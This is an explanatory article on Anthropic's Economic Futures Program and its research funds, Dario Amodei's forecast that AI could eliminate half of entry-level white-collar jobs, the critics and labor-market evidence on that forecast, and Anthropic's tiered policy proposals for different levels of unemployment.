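# Anthropic's Economic Futures Program and how it frames AI-driven economic disruption

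## The Economic Futures Program, from $50,000 grants to a $200 million fund

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that several former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own software. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for for-profit companies that want to weigh a social purpose alongside financial goals. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

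A month later, on 27 June 2025, Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program, which funds outside research on AI's economic effects and brings researchers and policymakers together to discuss them. The program started with grants of up to $50,000. By July 2026 it had become the Economic Futures Research Fund, a $200 million commitment to large trials of job programs, income support and other ways of preparing workers for what AI might do to the economy.

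### What the Economic Index records

The program builds on the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company began in February 2025. The Index consists of reports and public datasets, aggregated and anonymized, on which tasks people use Claude for and in which occupations and places. Many of Anthropic's competitors keep such data to themselves, according to BusinessGhana's *As job losses loom Anthropic launches program to track AI's economic fallout*. The fifth report covers usage in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research* page.

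Much of the interest in the Index comes from the distinction between automation, where AI does a task outright, and augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. Someone who gives Claude a spreadsheet and asks for a finished report is automating, while someone who writes the report herself and asks Claude to find flaws in the draft is augmenting. In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025), Anthropic reported that users were becoming more likely to delegate full tasks and were collaborating with Claude less. It expected the trend to speed up.

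Whether AI automates or augments a task is only a rough guide to whether it hurts or helps workers. A worker who delegates a dull task may spend the time on something else. If AI helps one person do the work of two, the second person may lose a job even though every conversation in the data looks like augmentation.

The Index also tracks only the use of Claude, although Anthropic's *Economics* page describes it as tracking how AI tools are used "around the world and across every sector of the economy". Claude's users are not a random sample of workers. Anthropic reported when it extended the program to Europe that users there turn to Claude most often for coding, while in the UK the most common use is academic research, writing and educational content. The data exclude office workers who use a rival chatbot instead and firms that use no AI. If more programmers sign up and hand Claude whole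 coding tasks, the automated share rises even if nobody else has changed how they work. The Index also covers only conversations, so it has no data on wages, hires or layoffs. Researchers studying displacement (workers losing their jobs or tasks because AI does the work) have to combine it with other sources.

### Small grants on a short deadline

When Anthropic launched the program, it described three "pillars": grants for researchers, forums for developing policy proposals, and an expansion of its Economic Index into datasets that follow AI use over time. It held the forums as symposia in Washington and London that autumn.

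The grants ranged from $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credits and help with analyzing Index data. Anthropic aimed them at academic economists, data scientists and PhD students with strong quantitative skills, who could use the money to buy data or hire assistants. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reported a plan for 20 to 50 awards worldwide, which would total at most $2.5 million in cash. *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) compared the program with OpenAI's academic program, NextGenAI, which had started four months earlier with $50 million in funding, computing resources and credits for work with 15 institutions. NextGenAI was a broader research program, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

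Anthropic's top priority was speed, and recipients had six months to finish and share their findings. "It doesn't necessarily have to be peer-reviewed," said Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy programs and partnerships, in an interview that BusinessGhana carried. This makes sense because peer review in economics is slow, and a careful paper about the AI models of 2025 might not reach policymakers until those models are long out of date. The drawback is that a quick, unreviewed study paid for by an interested company has fewer outside checks than almost any other kind of research, which makes it especially important that other people can examine and criticize it.

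Heck described the goal of the studies as working out "what is actually happening", and named both job loss and a large expansion of the economy as possibilities. Albergotti asked how current statistics could reveal much about the effects of future AI tools. Heck replied that people already use AI widely enough for its effects to show up in existing data, such as that of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and LinkedIn, and that researchers could meanwhile develop methods for studying larger effects before those arrive. Her second point seems stronger, because methods carry over to new models better than data from 2025 does.

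Anthropic planned to issue its first awards in mid-August 2025, and in November it opened the grants to researchers in the UK and the EU. There appears to be no public list of recipients and no published study that is readily identifiable as a product of the grants, though some may well exist that credit Anthropic in their acknowledgments. An outsider cannot tell how many of the planned 20 to 50 awards the company made, what the grantees studied or whether they met the deadline, which is a real gap for a program meant to build a shared base of evidence.

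### From $10 million to $200 million

In autumn 2025, Anthropic committed $10 million to expanding the program with more empirical research and symposia. On 10 June 2026, it announced the $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, called the sum an "initial" investment and said details were scant. Anthropic published the announcement alongside its Economic Policy Framework, a set of proposals for US policy at different levels of unemployment, which the fund is partly meant to test. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic paired the fund with a $150 million fellowship program and promised more news "soon" about a first pilot.

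Anthropic published the details on 22 July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The company expects most projects to cost between $5 million and $30 million, and it will not directly fund projects below $1 million. The smallest direct grant is therefore twenty times the largest under the old scheme. At the expected project size, $200 million would pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects.

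Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping small grants. It thinks it can have the most impact through large projects, and it had found it hard to expand its capacity to manage many small grants at once. The second reason concerns administration, not the quality of the small studies, and the agenda does not include their findings. Anthropic remained open to partners who could run a whole program of effective small pilots on its behalf.

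The kind of research has changed as well. The early grants mostly paid for measuring what AI was doing to the economy. The new fund is for finding out what would help, mainly through pilots, evaluations of existing programs and large randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign people or workplaces to a program by lottery and compare them with those who missed out. The agenda has five priorities:

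1. **Firms and workplaces.** Researchers could randomly assign teams to different ways of using AI, for example comparing systems that workers helped design with systems that came from the top down.
2. **Moving between jobs.** This covers retraining, job placement and licensing reform, and also apprenticeships that might build expertise if AI takes over the tasks that juniors used to learn on.
3. **Income support.** Ideas include unemployment insurance that extends automatically when a particular industry or occupation is in trouble, and long-running cash payments that are large enough to live on.
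4. **Worker stakes in growth.** Trials could give people investment accounts before any disruption arrives, or pay residents a return from AI infrastructure in their area. Anthropic also wants comparisons of the taxes that might fund such schemes.
5. **Public investment.** Pilots could pay for jobs in teaching, libraries, community health and similar services, or guarantee work to displaced and long-term unemployed people.

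The most unusual suggestion under the second priority is a "fire drill" for training programs. Anthropic proposes rapidly scaling up some promising programs for job seekers in one state to see how well they work. Researchers already know of some training programs that work well, especially ones built around a particular sector, but they don't know whether such programs could grow quickly in an emergency. A course that succeeds with a few hundred people may fail with fifty thousand because it runs out of teachers or because local employers run out of openings.

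This seems like a useful experiment because it tests for a weakness that an ordinary trial would miss. But most employers are still hiring in a normal year, so a drill held then would mainly show whether agencies can expand fast enough. It would reveal much less about whether graduates could find work in a slump caused by AI.

Large trials are also slow, which is the problem the six-month grants were meant to solve. Following people through retraining and into new jobs can take years, and Amodei's forecast ran to five years at most. Anthropic is therefore looking for research organizations that will publicly share what they learn at key milestones, on the view that an early signal can be more useful than a late answer. But early results can mislead. People don't earn much while they retrain, so almost any retraining program looks bad in its first year.

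The change also affects who can apply. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with a record of running large field experiments are eligible. Individuals may lead a project through their institution but may not apply on their own. A PhD student with a clever idea and a modest budget was close to the ideal applicant in 2025 but now needs the backing of a large organization.

No award from the fund appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is less significant than the lack of public information about the small grants, because less than five months had passed since the agenda came out and a $20 million trial takes time to design and review.

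### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a much larger new fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add a further 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, growth to $1.5 trillion would let the board raise the commitment to 7%.

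Anthropic used labor market impacts as its example when explaining the fund, although the fund is not specifically about jobs. The company pointed to the $200 million it had already committed and wrote that "given the pace of AI progress, bolder approaches may be needed". It mentioned large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations". These distributions could include cash payments to displaced workers, although Anthropic has not promised any.

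The legal structure would give Anthropic a lot of freedom. The fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, which the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) described as an entity within the company. Anthropic considered the usual form of a US tax-exempt charity but rejected it because it wanted to be able to switch between kinds of giving. It ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* reported that, as of 26 October, the stockholders still had to approve the plan and nobody had settled who would benefit or how the fund would make decisions. For now, the fund is a proposal that might one day pay for help with job losses.

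### Objections to company-funded research

The obvious worry is that Anthropic is paying for research on the effects of its own product. Bella DeVaan studies the donations of the very rich at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organization. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she said in a June 2026 interview for *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026). She thinks the public, not AI companies, must define the companies' charitable duties, and that governments should do their own research on the benefits and harms of AI.

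In the same article, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued that nobody can understand the disruption AI might bring without studying it and discussing the findings in public. She added that Anthropic runs its research and business teams separately so that researchers can report bad news. This is a fair defense of doing the research, but it doesn't fully answer DeVaan's point about who decides what gets studied. The two sides are closer on public research than this disagreement might suggest, because Anthropic's own policy proposals call for more money for government statistical agencies and for staff who can interpret the data.

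There is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates inconvenient topics. Its agenda invites studies of taxes on computing power and automation, though the company had acknowledged in October 2025 that such taxes would directly affect its revenue and profitability. In March 2026, its in-house economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found "limited evidence" that AI had affected joblessness so far, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). That result is hard to square with their chief executive's forecast, but a company that sells AI might be quite happy to publish the news that few people have lost their jobs to it.

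Influence over the choice of research questions is harder to detect than a slanted result. All five priorities concern how workers, employers and governments should adapt to AI, and none covers whether workers would do better if AI developers released new models more slowly. Applicants may propose other topics, but Anthropic has told them it is more likely to fund projects that fit the priorities.

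The program has few public safeguards for grantees' independence. Heck wanted it to be "politically agnostic" and to support people from a range of ideological backgrounds, and the requirement to share findings makes it harder to bury a result. But the July agenda contains no rule on whether Anthropic may see results before publication, ask for changes or end a trial early, and it does not identify who will choose the winners. Such terms may appear in the request for proposals or the grant contracts. Anthropic has well-known advisers, including Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. The company announced that he was joining the trust that forms part of its governance and would advise on economic research. Good advisers may improve the choice of projects, but they don't protect a grantee whose findings the company dislikes.

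A related concern is that Anthropic decides what goes into the Index and how to classify it, while outside researchers work from the aggregated version. Privacy is a good reason for this, but researchers have to take the classification largely on trust. The problem was most serious for the small grants, which came with advice on using Index data. It matters less for the new fund, because researchers can measure the results of a wage support or retraining trial through surveys and payroll records, without involving Claude.

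The $200 million fund is about 80 times the most that the first round of grants could have cost, but it is tiny relative to the problem. Split among a million displaced workers, it would give each of them $200. It is also about 0.02% of the $965 billion valuation that Gamboa reported for Anthropic in June 2026, though that comparison is harsh because a valuation reflects hopes about future profits, not cash in hand. DeVaan doubts that any AI company will willingly set aside enough of its profits to support everyone affected, and a research fund does not resolve that concern. The Public Benefit Fund might, since 5% of the shares would be worth about $48 billion on paper at the June valuation. Turning them into help for workers would require the stockholders' approval, buyers for the shares and a decision to spend the money that way.

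The program is also good publicity. Even before the launch, Albergotti reported, critics had accused Anthropic of using safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation. The timing of the later announcements raises the same suspicion. The $200 million pledge came within days of Anthropic confidentially filing to go public, and in a week when OpenAI was promising to spread the gains from AI and President Trump was talking about AI companies "giving back". In *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, Rao (2026) likewise placed the October announcement in the context of the coming share sale and growing public hostility to AI.

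A trial with a public design and public data can still be good, whatever its funder's motives were, and Albergotti thought that funding research would do more to prepare people than Amodei's "splashy predictions". But suspicion about Anthropic's motives is harder to dismiss because the company has publicized each increase in the program's budget, while the findings from the first year of grants remain hard to locate.

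## Dario Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs, its critics and the data

In a late May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei told Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He expected losses in technology, finance, law, consulting and other office professions, and he wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" them.

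### Two claims in one forecast

The forecast combines a claim about one kind of job with a claim about the whole labor market. The first claim could come true with hardly any layoffs. Suppose a law firm has 90 junior associates who each spend three years at that level, so it hires 30 a year. If it cuts hiring to 15 a year, it will have 45 juniors after three years without dismissing anyone.

More would have to happen for the unemployment claim to come true. The US labor force is about 170 million people and the unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, so a rate of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed people, and 20% about 27 million more. Those people would also have to keep looking for work without finding any, because people who take a worse job or stop looking don't count as unemployed.

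Whether losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs could push unemployment into Amodei's range depends on what "white-collar" means, which he did not define. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a count of about 32 million white-collar jobs. If a quarter of those are entry-level, losing half of them would add a little over two percentage points to unemployment, even if nobody found other work. A broad definition that includes all management, professional, sales and office jobs covers around 100 million people, and the same calculation gives an increase of about seven points. Reaching the bottom of Amodei's range therefore requires either the broad definition and almost no rehiring, or losses well beyond junior staff.

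In their March 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory did a similar calculation. If employers laid off the tenth of workers most exposed to AI, unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%.

Amodei also said "could" and gave no probability, which makes the forecast hard to score. If unemployment is 5% in 2030, he can fairly reply that he was describing a risk. Still, this is a reasonable way to talk about something a government might want to prepare for even if the chance of it happening is one in ten.

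### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

Amodei gave his full argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He said he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same path as the mechanization of farming, which is the best case for optimism. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and as machines took over nearly all of the work, people moved into factories and later into offices.

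Amodei's best argument is that AI can do many kinds of work. A graduate who can't get a job in finance can usually try consulting or law, since all three require similar general abilities, but AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new jobs economic growth creates, whereas a threshing machine couldn't do factory work.

Amodei also pointed to the speed of AI progress. Within two years, models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. He conceded that speed doesn't stop a labor market from eventually recovering, but said it makes the transition more painful.

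Another reason is that AI companies look for the parts of a job that a model leaves undone and train the next model to do them. Those parts can let people keep their jobs. If a machine makes widgets but someone has to load it, and loading takes 1% of the old effort, the same workers can make 100 times as many widgets.

Amodei expects AI to take over junior work first because it has been advancing from lower to higher levels of ability. He said Anthropic's models had gone from mediocre to very strong at coding, and he saw the same starting to happen in other office work. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs, Push Unemployment to 10–20%* quotes an interview in which he said that AI models are "already quite good at" much of what entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial professionals do. He worries that AI will displace people of lower general ability,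 rather than people with a particular skill, and that retraining won't help them.

This last step is the most speculative. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the workers most exposed to AI earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. AI may be affecting the most junior workers in each office profession first, but it has not started with the lowest-paid or least-educated workers overall.

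Amodei told Axios that he was speaking out because the makers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He thought most workers were unaware of this. According to the article, he and others feared that companies would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with AI. The public would notice only at the last stage, when there would be little time to prepare.

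### From a "bloodbath" to the Jevons paradox

In the January essay, Amodei softened his warning but kept its main number, writing that AI could "displace" or disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. His passage on the labor market did not repeat the figure of 10–20% unemployment. He also corrected readers who thought he was describing the present, and agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

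In May 2026 Amodei seemed to go further when he brought up the Jevons paradox at an Anthropic event for the finance industry in New York, sitting next to JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

The same can happen with labor. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract that takes ten hours. AI takes over nine of the hours and the price drops to $100. If clients now order ten times as many contracts, lawyers have as much work as before. If they order twenty times as many, law firms need to hire. If they order only three times as many, 70% of the lawyers' hours disappear. The outcome depends on how much more people buy when the price falls, which varies a lot. Small businesses might order many more contracts,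 but the number of divorces is unlikely to grow tenfold.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treated the remarks as a change of narrative. He suggested that either Amodei had changed his mind because of new evidence, or the gloomy version had become too damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing difficult regulators.

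But Amodei had used the same example in his January essay, with the same numbers (machines do 90% of a job and people do ten times as much of the remaining 10%). There he used it to describe a middle stage that ends once machines can do almost everything. In New York he spent longer on that stage, then added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption" anyway. He seems to have changed his emphasis for an audience of bankers.

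Amodei soon returned to the risk, writing in a policy essay that June that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 he said risks to employment could limit how fast the US deploys AI, though he opposed a pause by the US industry alone. A Chinese news report, 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), adds that he favored considering a global pause if countries could verify it. In 2025 he had said of AI progress that "you can't just step in front of the train and stop it". His view of the remedies has therefore changed more than his forecast, and he doesn't appear to have withdrawn either of his original numbers.

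The deadline is less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reported that Amodei repeated the prediction at Davos in January 2026, again with a range of one to five years. The fair deadline is May 2030, five years after the first interview, because the forecast could never fail if each repetition reset the deadline.

### The critics and Amodei's replies

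The most common objection is historical. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, called the forecast alarmist in July 2026, according to 金融界's *AI业内人士交锋技术性失业，阿莫迪称50%白领岗位1-5年或被取代* (2026). He argued that technological revolutions have always destroyed some occupations but have never caused lasting mass unemployment. He also thought people should ask economists about jobs rather than AI insiders, because he believed insiders' illusions and biases lead them to exaggerate. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and Amodei's former boss, had made the optimistic case in a 2024 essay, writing that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable.

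Amodei answers that earlier machines replaced only a small part of what people can do, so workers could always move to other work. He and LeCun are also partly talking about different periods. If unemployment reached 10% in 2029 and fell back by 2040, both Amodei's forecast and LeCun's claim about lasting unemployment would be right. Altman's lamplighter example doesn't help much with the five-year question either, because the lamplighter would have needed a job long before he could enjoy the prosperity.

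Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people*, published the week of the interview, reported that many economists expected a milder effect. They recalled that the personal computer and the internet had also prompted predictions of disaster for workers. Some companies had already found it harder to replace workers with AI than their announcements had suggested. The payments firm Klarna was hiring more support staff because customers wanted the option of talking to a person. IBM had predicted in 2023 that AI could replace around 8,000 jobs, but two years later it had replaced a couple of hundred human resources staff and was hiring more programmers and salespeople.

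*Workforce in motion*, a more recent forecast along these lines from the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026). It still projected that about 11 million workers would need a new occupation, and that only about one worker in seven would be able to move with little or no retraining. Even if there are enough jobs by the end of the decade, the forecast doesn't rule out a few bad years before then.

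Amodei accepts that companies adopt technology slowly, and said this is why his range runs to five years even though he expects AI capable of most work much sooner. However, his record gives some reason to think he underestimates the delay. According to Kahn, he predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was about 20–40%. If he makes the same mistake with jobs, unemployment could rise years later than he predicts, even if he is right about what AI can do.

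Some economists also argue from comparative advantage that people could find work even if AI were better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Amodei replied that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the small hassle of dealing with a human may outweigh what the human contributes, and that wages might be very low in any case. His point about wages is the stronger one, because people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on.

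Other critics think the warning is a sales pitch. If AI is about to do half of all junior office work, it is worth buying and investing in, and Axios reported the charge that AI leaders exaggerate to justify raising enormous sums. Kahn called the January essay partly a "novella-length marketing message", though he didn't think Amodei was insincere. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Already Here* (2026) complained of "gleeful pronouncements of job destruction" from AI executives, which other companies then used to justify layoffs.

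Amodei answers people who say he is hyping his product by asking, "Well, what if they're right?" He has also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which he noted was against his own interest. The proposal counts somewhat in his favor, although Anthropic would have to pay the tax only if it became law.

Critics said Amodei's alarming statements were a way to attract investors, and Lichtenberg suggested that the reassuring ones might be a way to placate regulators. If a commercial motive can explain either kind of statement, it's a poor guide to which is true, and labor market data is a better one.

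### Evidence from payrolls and surveys

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six US workers. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at a few big employers of programmers would not explain the result.

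A year later, using data through June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimated that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of less exposed peers. This figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier one, but they reported that the gap had widened steadily. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

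The 19% gap is measured relative to less exposed young workers, so part of it comes from job growth in that group, and it does not mean that 19% of the exposed workers lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89.

Massenkoff and McCrory approached the question by looking at unemployment. They first built a measure called observed exposure, the share of an occupation's task time spent on tasks for which people use Claude at work. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it enough at work. Time on tasks that Claude fully automates counts in full, and time on tasks where it assists counts at half. If a clerk spends 40% of her time on tasks that Claude automates and 20% on tasks where it assists, her job's observed exposure is 50%.

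Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had none. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks across computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33%.

The authors then used the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure. The gap in unemployment between the groups had risen slightly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the rise was indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would miss a rise in unemployment that affected both groups equally, and it relies on how people use a single company's model.

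The same researchers' hiring results were closer to the Stanford result. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, with no drop among older workers. The estimate was barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

McCrory made a stronger case for reassurance in an essay on X in July 2026. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasted the essay with Amodei's statements. McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far, and updated data again showed no rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI relative to less exposed workers. He predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

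He said this was because AI still depends on people. No occupation in the government's database has all of its tasks regularly done with Claude, and Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quoted him as saying that users with more expertise succeed more often and recover better from Claude's mistakes. That is better news for experienced workers than for those just starting out, who have little expertise for AI to amplify, and McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened.

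The largest estimate of missing jobs came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Irwin and Brown reported that the two groups found the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3–8% below its recent average.

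This is weaker evidence about AI than the Stanford study, because a trend line can't separate AI's effect from everything else that changed after 2019. The researchers named higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as possible causes. The Roosevelt Institute also pointed to a slowdown in summer jobs for teenagers, which AI hardly affects. But a general hiring slump would hurt young people in all occupations, so it doesn't easily explain why those in exposed occupations have done so much worse than their peers.

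### Why unemployment can stay normal while hiring is weak

Official statistics count people as unemployed if they have no job and are looking for one. Suppose ten of an accounting firm's 100 employees retire or leave for other jobs, and the firm replaces none of them. The firm has shrunk by 10% without anyone becoming unemployed. The ten graduates it would have hired may work in a shop, start a master's degree or stop looking, and none of those choices raises the unemployment rate. If they keep looking, the survey often has no previous occupation to record for them, so they don't appear as unemployed accountants.

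The numbers are also small relative to the workforce. Even if every one of the 1.5 million missing jobs corresponded to an unemployed person, the national unemployment rate would be only about 0.9 percentage points higher. The strain is easier to see among new graduates, whose unemployment rate was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

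Weak hiring with few layoffs is consistent with both the early stages of Amodei's sequence and an ordinary hiring slump, so it can't confirm that the last stage is coming.

A stable job market in a growing economy is also limited evidence against Amodei's warning. Advisor Perspectives (2026) cited Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, on the example of travel agents, whose employment held up through the internet boom of the late 1990s and fell rapidly only during and after the 2001 recession. Companies may put off replacing people while revenue is growing and then do it all at once when they need to cut costs.

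McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could be right, though a later rise in unemployment would have to be steeper. From June 2026, unemployment would have to climb nearly six points in under four years to reach even 10%. It rose by five points during the Great Recession of 2007–2009, so there is enough time, but such a rise would take a shock of about that size.

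## Policy proposals for different levels of job loss

Nobody knows whether US unemployment will stay near 4% or climb past 10%, so Anthropic sorts policy ideas by how bad job losses become. It first did this in an October 2025 list. Most of the ideas were other people's, and many came from a symposium in Washington. In June 2026, it did the same with its own recommendations.

### The symposia in Washington and London

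When Anthropic (2025) launched the Economic Futures Program, it described the symposia as forums to "develop and evaluate" policy proposals. It asked applicants for a brief of two or three pages with concrete, evidence-based recommendations that governments or organizations could adopt within 18 months, and it offered the winners travel costs and an honorarium. The deadline for the Washington symposium came four weeks after the launch, so most applicants probably submitted ideas they had already developed.

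The half-day Washington event took place at Georgetown University in September 2025. Amodei opened it, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark talked with economist Tyler Cowen, a member of the company's Economic Advisory Council. According to Anthropic's *Economic Futures Symposium proposals*, some winners gave "lightning talks" and others did not present on stage. The host's account, McCourt School of Public Policy's *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI’s impacts*, describes "high-level presentations", including one by Georgetown professor Andreas Kern on using AI to predict financial downturns.

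The London School of Economics (LSE) hosted the second symposium on 5 November. LSE (2025) had issued an open call with the same 18-month condition, and Anthropic expected more than a hundred experts to attend. According to LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities* (2025), the presenters included Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, Anna Valero of LSE and Maximilian Kasy of Oxford. The day ended with three roundtables, on labor market policy, on taxes and social insurance, and on governments' capacity to measure and respond to change.

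The roundtables seem to be the closest either event came to evaluating proposals. Neither host appears to have published scores, written critiques, cost estimates or a list of ideas participants rejected. In a half-day with many speakers, people have a few minutes to introduce each proposal but not enough time to find out whether it would work.

Anthropic called London the first of many forums, but there appears to be no public record of a later symposium in the same format. The closest was a Harvard event in September 2026, where Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economist, questioned McCrory. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that Furman asked whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said both, since it would augment Furman and displace the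 assistant. He also said his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology toward augmenting workers, and that he didn't know if this was possible.

### Nine ideas from October 2025

Anthropic published its first list of policy ideas three weeks before the London event. It sorted nine categories of ideas into those for nearly all scenarios, those for moderate disruption and those for fast-moving disruption. Anthropic said the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions, although it had long advocated one of them, faster permits for data centers and power lines.

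The proposals suited to nearly all scenarios include the Workforce Training Grant, which Abigail Ball presented in Washington. She developed it with Oren Cass at American Compass, a conservative think tank. The government would pay $10,000 a year to employers who create formal trainee positions, using money that now subsidizes higher education.

Grants to firms that hire trainees fit the hiring data, which suggest that young people are struggling to get a first job in occupations exposed to AI. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $60,000 in her first year and does work worth $52,000. A $10,000 grant makes her worth hiring. If AI can do most of her tasks and the value of her work falls to $30,000, the grant is too small. Some firms would also collect the grant for people they would have hired anyway.

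For moderate disruption, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose studying taxes on AI itself. One option is a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process and AI companies bill for. Another is a tax on compute, the chips and other hardware that AI runs on.

Which of the two taxes works better depends on who consumes the economy's resources. While people are the main consumers, a tax on tokens sold to end users works much like a sales tax and does little to discourage investment. But if AI systems eventually use 90% of AI's output themselves, to design chips and build more AI, a tax on sales to people would reach only the other 10%, and governments might have to tax the hardware. Korinek and Lockwood accept that this would distort investment, but they think it could become the only remaining way to capture some of the windfall.

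The ideas for fast-moving disruption include sovereign wealth funds, which are government-owned investment funds that would buy stakes in AI and share the returns with citizens. Such a fund would grow most when people need it most, because if AI takes over a lot of work, the owners of AI get rich, and the public would be among them. But the fund would have to be enormous to pay people much. A $1 trillion fund paying out 4% a year would give each of about 340 million Americans around $120 a year. A government with a large stake in AI companies would also have a financial reason to regulate them lightly.

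### The three tiers of the Economic Policy Framework

Anthropic (2026) took its own positions in the Economic Policy Framework, published on 10 June, when the latest unemployment rate was 4.3%.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans | Wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for retaining workers, job matching |
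| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically | Help for workers in hard-hit industries, basic-needs payments, rules to slow displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support | New taxes, ways to redistribute the proceeds, public investment in care, teaching and similar work |

Anthropic also wants some preparatory measures in every scenario. Statistical agencies would get more money, AI companies would have to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers, and a small government unit would watch for early signs of disruption. States would modernize their unemployment insurance systems, many of which took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic.

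The accounts in Tier 1 build on a new federal program that gives children investment accounts at birth. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults entering the workforce and to workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to every working-age adult. People could withdraw money for retraining or relocation. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, but under the proposal they could also hold shares in AI companies.

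The accounts have to start early because investments take time to grow. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 after 18 years but only $1,400 after five. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion job losses that happen soon. If Amodei's five-year timeline is right, most of what a displaced worker could withdraw would be the government's own deposits, so the size of those deposits, which the framework doesn't specify, would matter more than the returns.

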